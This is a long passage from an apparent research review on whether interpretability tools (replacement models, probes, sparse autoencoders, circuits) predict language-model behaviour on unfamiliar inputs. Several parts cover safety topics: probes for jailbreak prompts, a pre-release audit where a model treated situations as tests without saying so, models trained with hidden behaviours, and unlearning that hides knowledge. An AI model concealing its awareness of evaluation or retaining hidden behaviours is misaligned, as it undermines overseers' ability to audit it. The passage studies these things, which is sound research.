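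Other results suggest that the choice of fitting text often matters less. In *RACE* (2026), the choice of text changed most task results by less than 6%. In *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026), a model kept about 92% of its accuracy on mathematics when half its keys were replaced by linear predictions fitted to psychology text. Replacing values, the vectors that carry the information a head passes on, in the same way hurt performance much more. *CARE* (2026) compressed attention in the model Llama-3.1-8B. Average task accuracy was 43% after fitting to Wikipedia text, 46% after fitting to a broad crawl of the web and 50% after fitting to science questions like some of those in the test.

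*RACE*, *CARE* and the study of linear predictions mostly measure a proxy's accuracy, not its fidelity to the original network. A proxy that improves on the original, as one-hot attention did, would count as a success by accuracy, even though the improvement would be an error in an explanation of the original.

An explanation may fail on new inputs even when it uses exactly the right directions. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that a new distribution rotates the set of directions along which a model's activations are largest. They prove that the extra reconstruction error from keeping the old set grows with the square of its distance from the new one. They then took an explanation of GPT-2 based on a learned dictionary of features and rotated it exactly onto the new directions. This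 lowered its score from 0.74 to 0.44 on a test of whether the features it identified affected the output. Refitting the dictionary to the new activations as well raised the score to 0.96.

That refit needed only about 2,000 activation vectors from the new text and no correct answers, so it is easy to do once the new inputs exist. It doesn't help predict how a model will behave on inputs that nobody has collected.

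### Larger models and larger replacements

Friedman and colleagues studied transformers that were tiny by current standards and simplified one component at a time. They expected that simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger failures. One reason is that each simplified part changes the inputs to later parts, which can push those inputs outside the distribution the later parts were fitted to. In Mistral 7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, Salfati replaced the last of the 32 blocks with a linear formula, and perplexity rose by only 1.71. Replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151.

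In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a component in nearly every layer of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to several later layers at once. With the largest transcoder, the modified model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The researchers deliberately made this set hard by leaving out tokens the original predicted with high confidence. To study a single prompt, they add corrections that make the outputs match exactly, but those corrections apply only to that prompt.

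Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a replacement with no error on its training data could have learned a different function and so fail on out-of-distribution inputs. They hope that training on broad data and matching every layer, not just the final output, will reduce this risk, but matching every layer doesn't remove it. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder to imitate a layer that computes absolute values, with one input repeated so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognized this input and produced its answer, although the original layer had no such mechanism. Repetition combined with pressure to use few features caused this, not low variance. In this example, the memorized feature largely disappeared when the transcoder was also trained to respond to small changes in its input as the original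 layer does.

These replacement models also leave out the attention computation that Friedman and colleagues simplified. They reuse the original attention weights, so they can show what information a head moved from a position but not why its keys and queries selected that position. That selection is most of what needs explaining about the copying head.

In *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation*, Yu, Wang and Chen (2026) tested new inputs more directly and at larger scale. They replaced several blocks of a 1.7-billion-parameter language model with a simpler module, training one version to reproduce the output of the missing blocks and another to predict the next token. On familiar text, the version trained to predict tokens did better, with a perplexity about 17% lower. Under distribution shift, the ranking reversed in all nine comparisons. The study scored both versions by how well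 they predicted text, so it doesn't show which stayed closer to the original model's outputs.

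## Do circuits and features found on one dataset keep their role on another?

Like simplified copies of a network, four tools for finding individual parts of a network's computation depend on the text that researchers used to fit them: linear probes, steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and circuits. Researchers often test these tools on inputs that are new to the tool but not to the model. For example, they might fit a tool to English text and test it on French, which the model saw in training. This is easier than a test on inputs that are also new to the model, but some tools still fail it.

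### How each tool depends on its data

A linear probe is a classifier that reads a property of the input, such as whether a request is harmful, from a network's activations. Researchers run the network on labeled examples, record an activation vector x for each, and choose weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. The probe can use any difference between the two groups, including accidental ones. In a 2025 study, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind noticed that only the harmless group of their examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks.

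A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a network's activations to change its output. One common recipe subtracts the average activation on one set of examples from the average on a contrasting set:

v = (average x over polite replies) − (average x over rude replies)

If the polite replies also happen to be longer, v will partly encode length, and adding it may lengthen the output.

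A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary of features without labels. Each feature is a direction dᵢ, and the SAE approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their approximation of x is

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, with fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + cᵢ)

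where fᵢ(x) measures how strongly feature i is active. Training minimizes

average over the training text of [‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖]

The squared error rewards accuracy, and the term weighted by λ discourages the SAE from using many features at once.

The dataset affects which features a dictionary learns because training minimizes an average over the dataset's tokens. Suppose the dictionary has room for one more feature, and ignore the λ term. Adding a feature for a concept that occurs once in 1,000 tokens, and reducing the squared error by 2 each time, would lower the average error by 0.002. Adding one for a concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens, and reducing the error by 20 each time, would lower the average by only 0.0002, so the dictionary would learn the more common concept. In text where the rare concept is 100 times as common, its feature would lower the average by 0.02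 and would be learned instead. The dataset also affects how features are named, because people usually look at the passages that activate a feature most before naming it.

The circuit that researchers find for a task depends on the prompts they use to represent it. They ablate components and keep those whose removal changes the output enough on average, so they may discard a component that matters on only 1% of the prompts.

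On new data, a feature can fail in three ways:

| Failure | How a researcher could detect it |
|---|---|
| The dictionary lacks the feature | A probe finds the concept in the original activations but not in the SAE's approximation of them |
| The feature means something other than its label | It stays inactive on new examples of the concept, or responds to something else |
| The feature no longer drives the output | It is active in the right places, but changing it doesn't have the expected effect |

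More varied training text might fix a missing feature. It would not fix a wrong label or a lost connection to the output.

### Features that the dictionary lacks

Smith and colleagues tested whether SAE features help detect unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Their 4,046 training examples included jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's refusals) and harmless prompts that quoted harmful text, for instance to ask how many words it contained. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as listing synonyms.

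Smith and colleagues measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones. A probe limited to one SAE feature couldn't fit the training set. With about 20 features, a probe was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. The researchers had expected probes with few features to generalize better than the ordinary probe, since they have fewer ways to pick up accidental patterns. They had also used SAE features to find and remove accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, which may have helped the ordinary probe.

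To see whether the dictionary had lost relevant information, they trained linear probes on the SAE's approximations of the activations. Using these approximations lowered AUC by only 0.0018 on held-out familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on new prompts, about 27 times as much. The missing information, like the directions that Friedman and colleagues dropped, mattered mainly on new inputs.

The SAE's training text was partly responsible for the gap between the SAE-based probes and the ordinary probe, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. The original SAE was trained on the chat model's activations on general text formatted as user prompts, with no model replies. Further training on real chats closed about half the gap. Kissane and colleagues had reported a similar benefit from chat data in 2024. But adding the probe's own training prompts to the SAE's data made no significant difference, and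 the loss from using the SAE's approximations fell only from 0.048 to 0.039.

A dictionary can also lack most of the true features of its own training data. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew which features an SAE should find. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of them, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a particular feature is in the dictionary.

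Chance also affects which features an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They paired up the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction). Two SAEs for a small Pythia model shared 42% of their features, and two larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear interpretations, so a single training run can miss interpretable features.

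Variation between training runs complicates any comparison between datasets. If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on news and another trained on chats share only 30% of their features, the mismatch may come from this variation rather than from the difference in text. A researcher would need several runs on each dataset to separate the two effects.

The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on fewer activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million activations to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction scores were close to the reference throughout. Even within the same stream of text, selecting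 activations that were far apart, instead of at random, usually made the features' automatic descriptions more accurate, but it made reconstruction worse.

The instability may be less serious than it looks from these percentages. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) in which features that changed between runs carried little information needed for reconstruction or prediction. Those features also fell within low-dimensional regions that did recur. Different runs may therefore divide the same region differently, so a claim about the region could hold in every run even if a claim about one feature does not.

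### Features that mean something else

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE-based probes on a wider range of tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and, for eight of them, created or borrowed a version with shifted inputs, such as a different language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. SAE-based probes often transferred worse to these versions than ordinary logistic regression did.

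The researchers thought the probes might have done worse on shifted inputs because they relied on irrelevant features, or because the relevant features themselves didn't carry over. To test the first explanation, they took probes with eight features and had a language model rank the features by how relevant their descriptions seemed. On two of the three tasks they examined, keeping only the top feature improved AUC on shifted inputs by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, so irrelevant features couldn't be the main cause.

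One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The top feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active in English and completely inactive in French. The feature therefore represented something narrower than its description suggested.

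Some features in Claude 3 Sonnet transferred much better. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, this feature had the highest average activation in each language. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Three other features, for brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure, responded to relevant images too. Claude 3 Sonnet itself accepts images as input. It seems to use the same direction for the bridge in text and in images, and an SAE could find that direction from text alone.

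Templeton and colleagues caution that they chose the four features because they were easy to interpret, not because they were typical. They also distinguish specificity (when the feature is active, the concept is present) from sensitivity (when the concept is present, the feature is active). Their evidence for specificity was strong, at least when the features were highly active. Sensitivity was harder to measure, partly because a feature may represent something narrower than its label. The living-room feature had this problem, since it could be highly specific and still not activate for any French living room.

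The bridge and living-room results come from different models, with dictionaries of about 34 million and 131,000 features. Neither result shows what share of features carries over to a new language or to images.

Testing a feature on new inputs can also correct its label. Templeton and colleagues first noticed one feature when it responded to a misspelled variable name in Python. It also responded to similar mistakes in C and Scheme code and to division by zero, but not to a misspelled word in an English sentence. The original example fit both "Python typos", which is too narrow a label, and "typos", which is too broad.

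### Do weak probes mean bad features?

Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected in a discussion of the Google DeepMind results that sparse probing is a poor test of a dictionary. He argued that even if an SAE completely decomposed activations into understandable features, a probe limited to a few of them might not transfer much better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few concepts. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues did something similar when they removed irrelevant features, but a language model ranked the features, and removing them helped only a little.

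Neel Nanda, of the Google DeepMind team, replied that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs. He would have accepted slightly worse performance, but a large gap suggested to him that either the SAEs were poor or harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model. Marks's objection also only partly applies to the test on the SAE's approximations, where the probe wasn't limited to a few features and still performed worse.

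Another commenter pointed out that the model's own concept of harm may differ slightly from the benchmark's. If so, a dictionary could describe the model correctly and still do worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behavior instead, such as whether it refuses a request.

Smith and colleagues kept the label "harmful" even when a jailbreak worked and the model complied, so their probes were tested for accuracy (whether they matched a human judgment about the prompt) rather than fidelity (whether they matched the model's response). The human judgment is the right target for a safety filter, but a probe's success in predicting it is only indirect evidence that anyone has understood the model, and a failure is only indirect evidence against the dictionary.

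### Features that no longer drive the output

A feature can be active whenever its concept is present and still have no effect on the output. Templeton and colleagues tested for effects by clamping features, or fixing them at a chosen value while the model runs. Clamping the bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value made the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Clamping the code-error feature to a high value made the model produce an error message for code that had no error. When they clamped a feature linked to addition while the model read a function that multiplied 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and said that the function returned a sum.

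The researchers had named these features from texts where they were active, then intervened in texts where they were inactive, so the results confirmed predictions about new contexts. But a value several times higher than normal is far from anything the model usually produces. Clamping a feature to such a value shows what it can do, which may differ from what it does on an ordinary prompt. Some effects also depended on details of the prompt. For example, clamping the code-error feature to a strongly negative value could lead the model to rewrite faulty code correctly, but not with every prompt.

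Later work on steering has been less favorable to SAEs. Smith and colleagues cite negative results from Wu and colleagues. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that a model's individual neurons steer its behavior about as well as trained methods. Steering with neurons requires no dictionary or labeled examples, so nothing has to be fitted to a dataset. But people still have to find out what each neuron does. Shone and Dunlap did this partly by looking at the passages that activated each neuron most, so a neuron's label can still depend on the data.

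In the jailbreak experiment, a feature may have lost its effect. The ordinary probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even in prompts designed to get past the model's refusals. If the model normally uses the same information to decide whether to refuse, then during a successful jailbreak the information is still present but no longer leads to a refusal, and an analyst who predicted a refusal because the feature was active would be wrong.

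Smith and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses the direction their probe found, and it may not. A probe can succeed with a direction that correlates with the label but never affects the model's output. A commenter on their work reported that, in earlier experiments, directions found by linear probes classified well but were useless for steering, while the difference between two group averages worked for both classification and steering.

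Changing a model can also stop a feature from affecting the output. Shone and Dunlap studied "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The knowledge would seem gone from the model's answers, but a test of its internals might suggest that the model could still answer. Predicting the model's behavior requires knowing whether the knowledge still affects its output. Attention heads raise the same issue, because removing one may change the output on some kinds of input but not others.

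### Circuits across prompts and models

A circuit is a claim about which components drive the output, so it can fail when different components drive that output instead. Most studies can't detect this because, as Biderman and colleagues point out, they examine only one model, often at a single point in its training. Researchers who find a circuit in the smallest GPT-2 typically don't know whether the next larger one has it too, or whether the same model would have it if trained from a different random start.

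Biderman and colleagues cite one exception, a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues that followed circuits through training and across model sizes. The high-level mechanisms were consistent, but the specific neurons were not. The interchangeable circuits in Pythia fit this pattern. In both cases, a description such as "the model finds an earlier occurrence of this name and copies what followed" would have carried over better than a list of components. But the broader description is less useful to someone who wants to know which component to disable.

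There is some evidence that individual neurons keep their functions when developers train a finished model further. Shone and Dunlap compared models before and after such training, including models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviors. They found that the training reused functions the neurons already had. An explanation of the original model may therefore help an auditor examine a modified one, even if the two behave quite differently.

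### How the laboratories rate these tools

After the probing experiments and several negative results elsewhere, Smith and colleagues said their team would give less priority to basic research on SAEs. They thought SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability, but still useful for exploring unexplained behavior and finding flaws in datasets. They were more optimistic about using linear probes, which take little compute, to monitor models. In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* a broader shift from trying to reverse-engineer networks to working directly on practical safety problems.

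Anthropic has moved toward tools that describe activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation vector into text and another to turn the text back into the vector. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, as in an SAE, and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their audit findings with independent methods.

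Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now puts more weight on work that could help AI safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output may reveal less. Lindsey also acknowledges that completely explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. It has been easier to make progress on tools that translate activations into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them in production. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

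## Can what is seen inside a model predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs?

The tools in the previous section often did worse on new text, but an imperfect tool may still help predict what a model will do there. Two studies tried to make such predictions from a model's internals. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted behavior best from values that a model uses to reach its answers. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found patterns that predict a model's behavior even though removing them leaves that behavior unchanged or strengthens it.

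### Does the model still compute the usual variable?

Huang and colleagues wanted to predict whether a language model's answer to a new prompt is correct, without knowing the correct answer. They used tasks that earlier researchers had at least partly explained. In one, the prompt says that Anna and Ben were working at the school and that Ben decided to give a book to someone. The model has to output the name that appears only once, which is Anna. The proposed algorithm works out whether the unrepeated name came first or second, then outputs the name in that position. The position is a variable in this algorithm, and its value here is "first".

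To find where the model stores the position, Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as the one about Anna and Ben, and record its activations. The position is "first".
2. Choose a base prompt with the other position. For example, Carl and Dana are working and Carl gives away the book, so the answer is Dana.
3. Run the base prompt, but replace the part of the activations thought to hold the position with the same part from the source prompt.
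4. Check the output. If that part does hold the position, the model should now answer Carl, the first name in the base prompt. If it answers Anna, the swap has carried over a name instead of a position.

The position doesn't have to sit in particular neurons. A method called distributed alignment search looks for a set of directions in the activation vector r that hold it. If P is the projection onto those directions, the swap is

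r_new = r_base − P r_base + P r_source

Training adjusts the directions so that the swaps produce the algorithm's predicted outputs as often as possible. Huang and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs of familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly.

They then used the same swap to check new prompts, a method they call counterfactual simulation. Suppose a new prompt contains Chinese names and the model answers with the first of them. If it used its normal method, its activations should contain the value "first". The researchers copy the position part of those activations into k familiar prompts, one at a time, and count how often the model outputs the first name there:

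score = (number of familiar prompts where the model outputs the first name) / k

A high score suggests that the model found its answer in the usual way, so the researchers predict that the answer is correct. A low score suggests that the position is garbled or that the model found its answer another way. But the check compares the variable with the model's own answer, so it can miss an error. If the model clearly encodes "first" when that is the wrong position, and then answers with the first name, the score is still high.

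Huang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on five tasks. The model had to pick out the unrepeated name, judge whether a price fell within a range, name a city's country, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and obey an instruction to pretend not to know Harry Potter. For each task, the researchers chose two ways of changing the prompts that left the task the same but made the model less accurate.

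They measured success with AUC-ROC (the AUC of the previous section), which here is the chance that a method scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. They compared counterfactual simulation with the model's confidence (the probability it gave its own output) and with linear probes trained on right and wrong answers. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and improved average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

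| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Counterfactual simulation | Best confidence score | Probe on the last word of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepeated name, Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Price range, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Exam questions, distracting option | 65% → 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |

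The probes' performance on familiar prompts was a poor guide to their performance on unfamiliar ones. On the price task, the probe scored 0.955 on familiar prompts, better than counterfactual simulation's 0.907, but its score fell to 0.627 when the currency format changed. On the name task, the probe's score fell from 0.822 to 0.444, worse than guessing, when the researchers rephrased the prompt.

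Confidence worked well when the model was mostly accurate, but less well when it made more errors. In the city task, the prompt could include two worked examples from a single country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation tied at about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

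Confidence in the answer's key words most clearly outperformed counterfactual simulation on the longer Harry Potter passages, scoring 0.931 against 0.860. These passages barely affected the model's accuracy. But the same kind of confidence measure scored only 0.491 when the researchers rephrased the question, so a user would need to know in advance which changes it works for.

As in many of the tests in the previous section, the model had probably been trained on inputs like these, although the explanation was developed without them. Llama's training data almost certainly included Chinese names and other currencies. Huang and colleagues couldn't inspect that data, which is partly why they define a shift relative to the mechanism that solves the task.

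The test sets also contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes the method look more useful than it might be in practice. If a model is 96% accurate, and a check catches 90% of its wrong answers but also flags 10% of its right ones, only about 27% of the flagged answers are wrong.

The method also needs an explanation to start from. For the exam questions, which range from abstract algebra to international law, researchers understood only how the model handles the multiple-choice format. On familiar exam questions, counterfactual simulation scored slightly lower than confidence (0.785 against 0.810). The method also requires running the model on each new prompt before checking the answer, so it can't be used to predict in advance which kinds of prompt will cause trouble.

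### Forecasting which rule a network learned

Li and colleagues tried to forecast the behavior of whole models from familiar inputs alone. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets, using data that fitted two different rules. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones.

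| String | Depth after each bracket | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule | Kind of string in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | accept | accept | accept | yes |
|)) | 1, 0, −1, −2 | reject | reject | accept | yes |
|)( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | accept | reject | accept | no |
| )()( | −1, 0, −1, 0 | accept | reject | reject | no |

The networks were all trained on the same data, but they differed in their number of layers (one to three), number of attention heads, random starting weights, order of training data and weight decay, a penalty that discourages large weights. All of them classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. Li and colleagues then gave them 1,000 new strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an improper order, like the last two in the table. Sixty-six networks followed the counting rule and accepted every string,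 while another 28 mostly followed the nesting rule and rejected at least 90%.

A third group of 18 networks followed neither rule on new strings. They accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. They can't have relied on this first-symbol rule for familiar strings, because it would wrongly accept about half of those they should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that the rest of the network learned to override it on familiar strings but not on new ones. Many other one-layer networks seemed to pass through a first-symbol phase during training, which supports this explanation. All 18 networks had one layer and were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove parts that a network no longer needs. An explanation tested only on familiar strings could leave out the first-symbol rule and still match every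 output.

To forecast which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues looked at where its attention heads put their weight at the end of a familiar string, when the network makes its decision. Some heads gave every violation, meaning a position where the depth was below 0, more attention than any other position, or gave every violation less. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. Comparing totals does not obviously require tracking violations, so they expected networks with hierarchical heads to be more likely to follow the nesting rule.

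They were largely right. Among the two- and three-layer networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings. The absence of such a head was less informative, because 32% of the networks that rejected most of the new strings didn't have one. Li and colleagues also tested forecasts on networks they had held out, and compared them with forecasts based on the training settings alone:

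| Basis for the forecast | AUC-ROC on randomly chosen held-out networks | AUC-ROC on networks with an unseen combination of layers and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| A hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When similar networks were available for comparison, knowing how a network had been trained was more useful for predicting its behavior on unfamiliar inputs than looking inside it. This was partly because one-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. Looking inside became useful when the combination of settings was new, as it usually is for a developer with a new model.

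Li and colleagues repeated the forecast with 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. In training, a model might have to turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It could learn to front either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, because these were always the same word in the training examples. They differ in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first rule moves "doesn't" and the second moves "does".

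The researchers looked for heads that attended strongly to the main clause's auxiliary in familiar sentences, and found at least one in 59 of the 79 models. Of these 59 models, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences. The reported figures imply that about 67% of all the models followed this rule, so knowing that a model has such a head improves the prediction only modestly. It is also impossible to tell from the familiar sentences whether the head attends to the main clause's auxiliary or just the first one. To the extent that the attention pattern predicts behavior, it does so because the pattern and the rule tend to occur in the same models.

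### Heads that oppose the rule they predict

Li and colleagues next tested whether the hierarchical heads in the bracket networks helped apply the nesting rule. They ablated attention by making every head spread its weight equally over all earlier positions, then measured how many of the new strings each network still rejected.

The effect of ablation depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always attend to violations, and networks with these heads followed the nesting rule less well after ablation. Sign-matching heads attend to violations if the string ends below depth 0 and to the other positions if it doesn't. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule better after ablation, even though the heads were about as strongly associated with the rule as violation-detecting heads. The researchers saw the same difference when they ablated one head at a time and when they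 replaced each head's attention with its average pattern.

A sign-matching head could make it harder for a model to recognize that the string `)(` is badly nested. The string ends at depth 0, so the head attends to the three positions that look fine and away from the one that proves the nesting is wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that such heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on new strings.

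However, the opposing effect appeared only when the researchers classified heads by what they did on new strings. When they classified heads by what they did on familiar strings, as in the forecasts, ablating either type tended to make networks follow the nesting rule less well. This may be partly because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favoring violations on new ones. The experiment therefore shows that a head can be associated with a rule and still oppose it, but an analyst who had seen only familiar strings couldn't have reliably identified the opposing heads.

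In the question-forming models, however, ablating the heads that had helped to predict the main-clause rule changed how often models followed it by less than one percentage point on average. Li and colleagues therefore present the opposing heads as proof that such cases exist, and don't claim that they are typical.

Ablation also lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often had a large effect on new ones. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. Like the simplified copies that Friedman and colleagues studied, the ablated networks could do well on familiar inputs but poorly on new ones. Li and colleagues suggest that backup components compensate for the loss on familiar inputs but become unreliable elsewhere. If so, the lack of change on familiar inputs after ablating a component is only weak evidence that the component doesn't matter.

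### Does a useful predictor have to be a cause?

The two studies mostly answer different questions. Li and colleagues forecast how whole models will perform, which would help a bank that has trained 50 versions of a model find the ones that will cope with a new market. Counterfactual simulation forecasts a single output, so it suits a bank that already uses one model and doubts its answer to today's application.

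They do conflict on one general claim. Huang and colleagues write that only features a model uses to make its predictions can reliably signal its behavior. But Li and colleagues found attention heads that carry some information about a model's behavior on new sentences, even though ablating them changes almost nothing. The claim is therefore too strong when applied to comparisons between models.

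The idea that a feature must affect a model's output to predict its behavior on unfamiliar inputs is more plausible within a single model than across many training runs. Across runs, whatever leads a network to learn about nesting may produce both an attention head and a rule, so the head can predict the rule even if it doesn't affect the output. Within one trained model the weights are fixed, so an unused feature can track correct answers only because both depend on the input. For example, the feature might respond to short prompts, which are also easy. A change in the inputs can break that link, which may be why the probes' scores collapsed.

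Even a variable that causes a model's answer may not predict whether that answer is correct. Huang and colleagues found some values in early layers that passed interchange interventions almost perfectly but predicted correctness poorly. They think the model computes these values easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. A variable is useful for predicting correctness only if it tends to be wrong when the answer is wrong.

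The disagreement reflects two views of what an explanation is for. On the causal view, researchers understand a model when they have identified the parts that produce its behavior, and interventions are the best test of whether they have. Huang and colleagues start from the idea that a model will generalize if and only if it has learned a correct algorithm for the task. Li and colleagues take an instrumentalist position, after the view in philosophy of science that theories are tools for predicting observations and needn't describe what is really there. They think hierarchical structure belongs in a scientific account of a network if it helps predict what the network does. They compare their approach to genetics, where correlational studies have linked red hair to how people respond to painkillers, and editing a single gene can disturb unrelated processes.

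A forecast can succeed without identifying a cause, as the instrumentalists argue, and the weak correlation between ablation effects shows that causal tests also have problems with new inputs. But a correlation across models can fail in new settings too. The hierarchical-head forecast fell from 0.85 to 0.73 when the training settings were new. An engineer couldn't tell from the correlation alone how far it would fall for a different architecture, or what to change in a model. Removing a sign-matching head because it looked like the source of the nesting rule would have had the opposite of the intended effect. Li and colleagues also had hundreds of networks whose behavior on new inputs they could check, which nobody has for a large commercial model.

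Lee and colleagues argue that prediction is the strongest form of evaluation if researchers state in advance what should happen under specified conditions. They rate four common families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None meets all three standards, and attention patterns meet none. The bracket networks are a partial counterexample because their attention patterns predicted behavior on new inputs.

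### Predicting a particular mistake

A forecast is more impressive if it specifies an input and how the model will fail on it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) made such a forecast for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how the model decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. In their main example, each line can hold 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". Adding a space and the word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model has to start a new line.

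The model receives tokens of varying length and no image of the page, so it has to count characters internally. Gurnee and colleagues found that it represents the count as a position along a curve that lies almost entirely within six dimensions of its activations. Attention heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate the space left on the line, which the model then compares with the length of the next word.

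Two interventions supported the explanation. Removing the dimensions that hold the count had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the activations for a count of 42 with the average activations for other counts could change whether the model broke the line.

In an earlier version of the study, on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the researchers then looked for a way to fool the model. Some of the heads involved in counting look back from one line break to the previous one. The researchers noticed that, in a wider range of text, these heads sometimes look back to the characters @@ instead. This string appears in git diffs, which record changes to code, and a line's count may need to start there. They therefore inserted @@ into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line.

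The insertion distracted the counting heads and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 before the insertion. The researchers then tried 180 different pairs of characters to see whether any odd string would do the same. Most had a moderate effect and left a line break as the most likely next token. A few had a large effect, and most of these looked like symbols from code. Pairs that distracted the heads more also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

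This is good evidence for the explanation because the prediction about the intermediate step could also have been wrong. If @@ had disrupted the line break without distracting the heads, the proposed mechanism would have been wrong even though the forecast was right. The test input was also probably rare in training, since the model had presumably seen plenty of both code changes and prose but seldom @@ in the middle of a sentence.

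The researchers learned which heads to watch by studying line breaks in prose, but their forecast also relied on text from elsewhere, which showed what those heads might do. They could easily have missed a string that affects the same heads but didn't appear in the text they searched.

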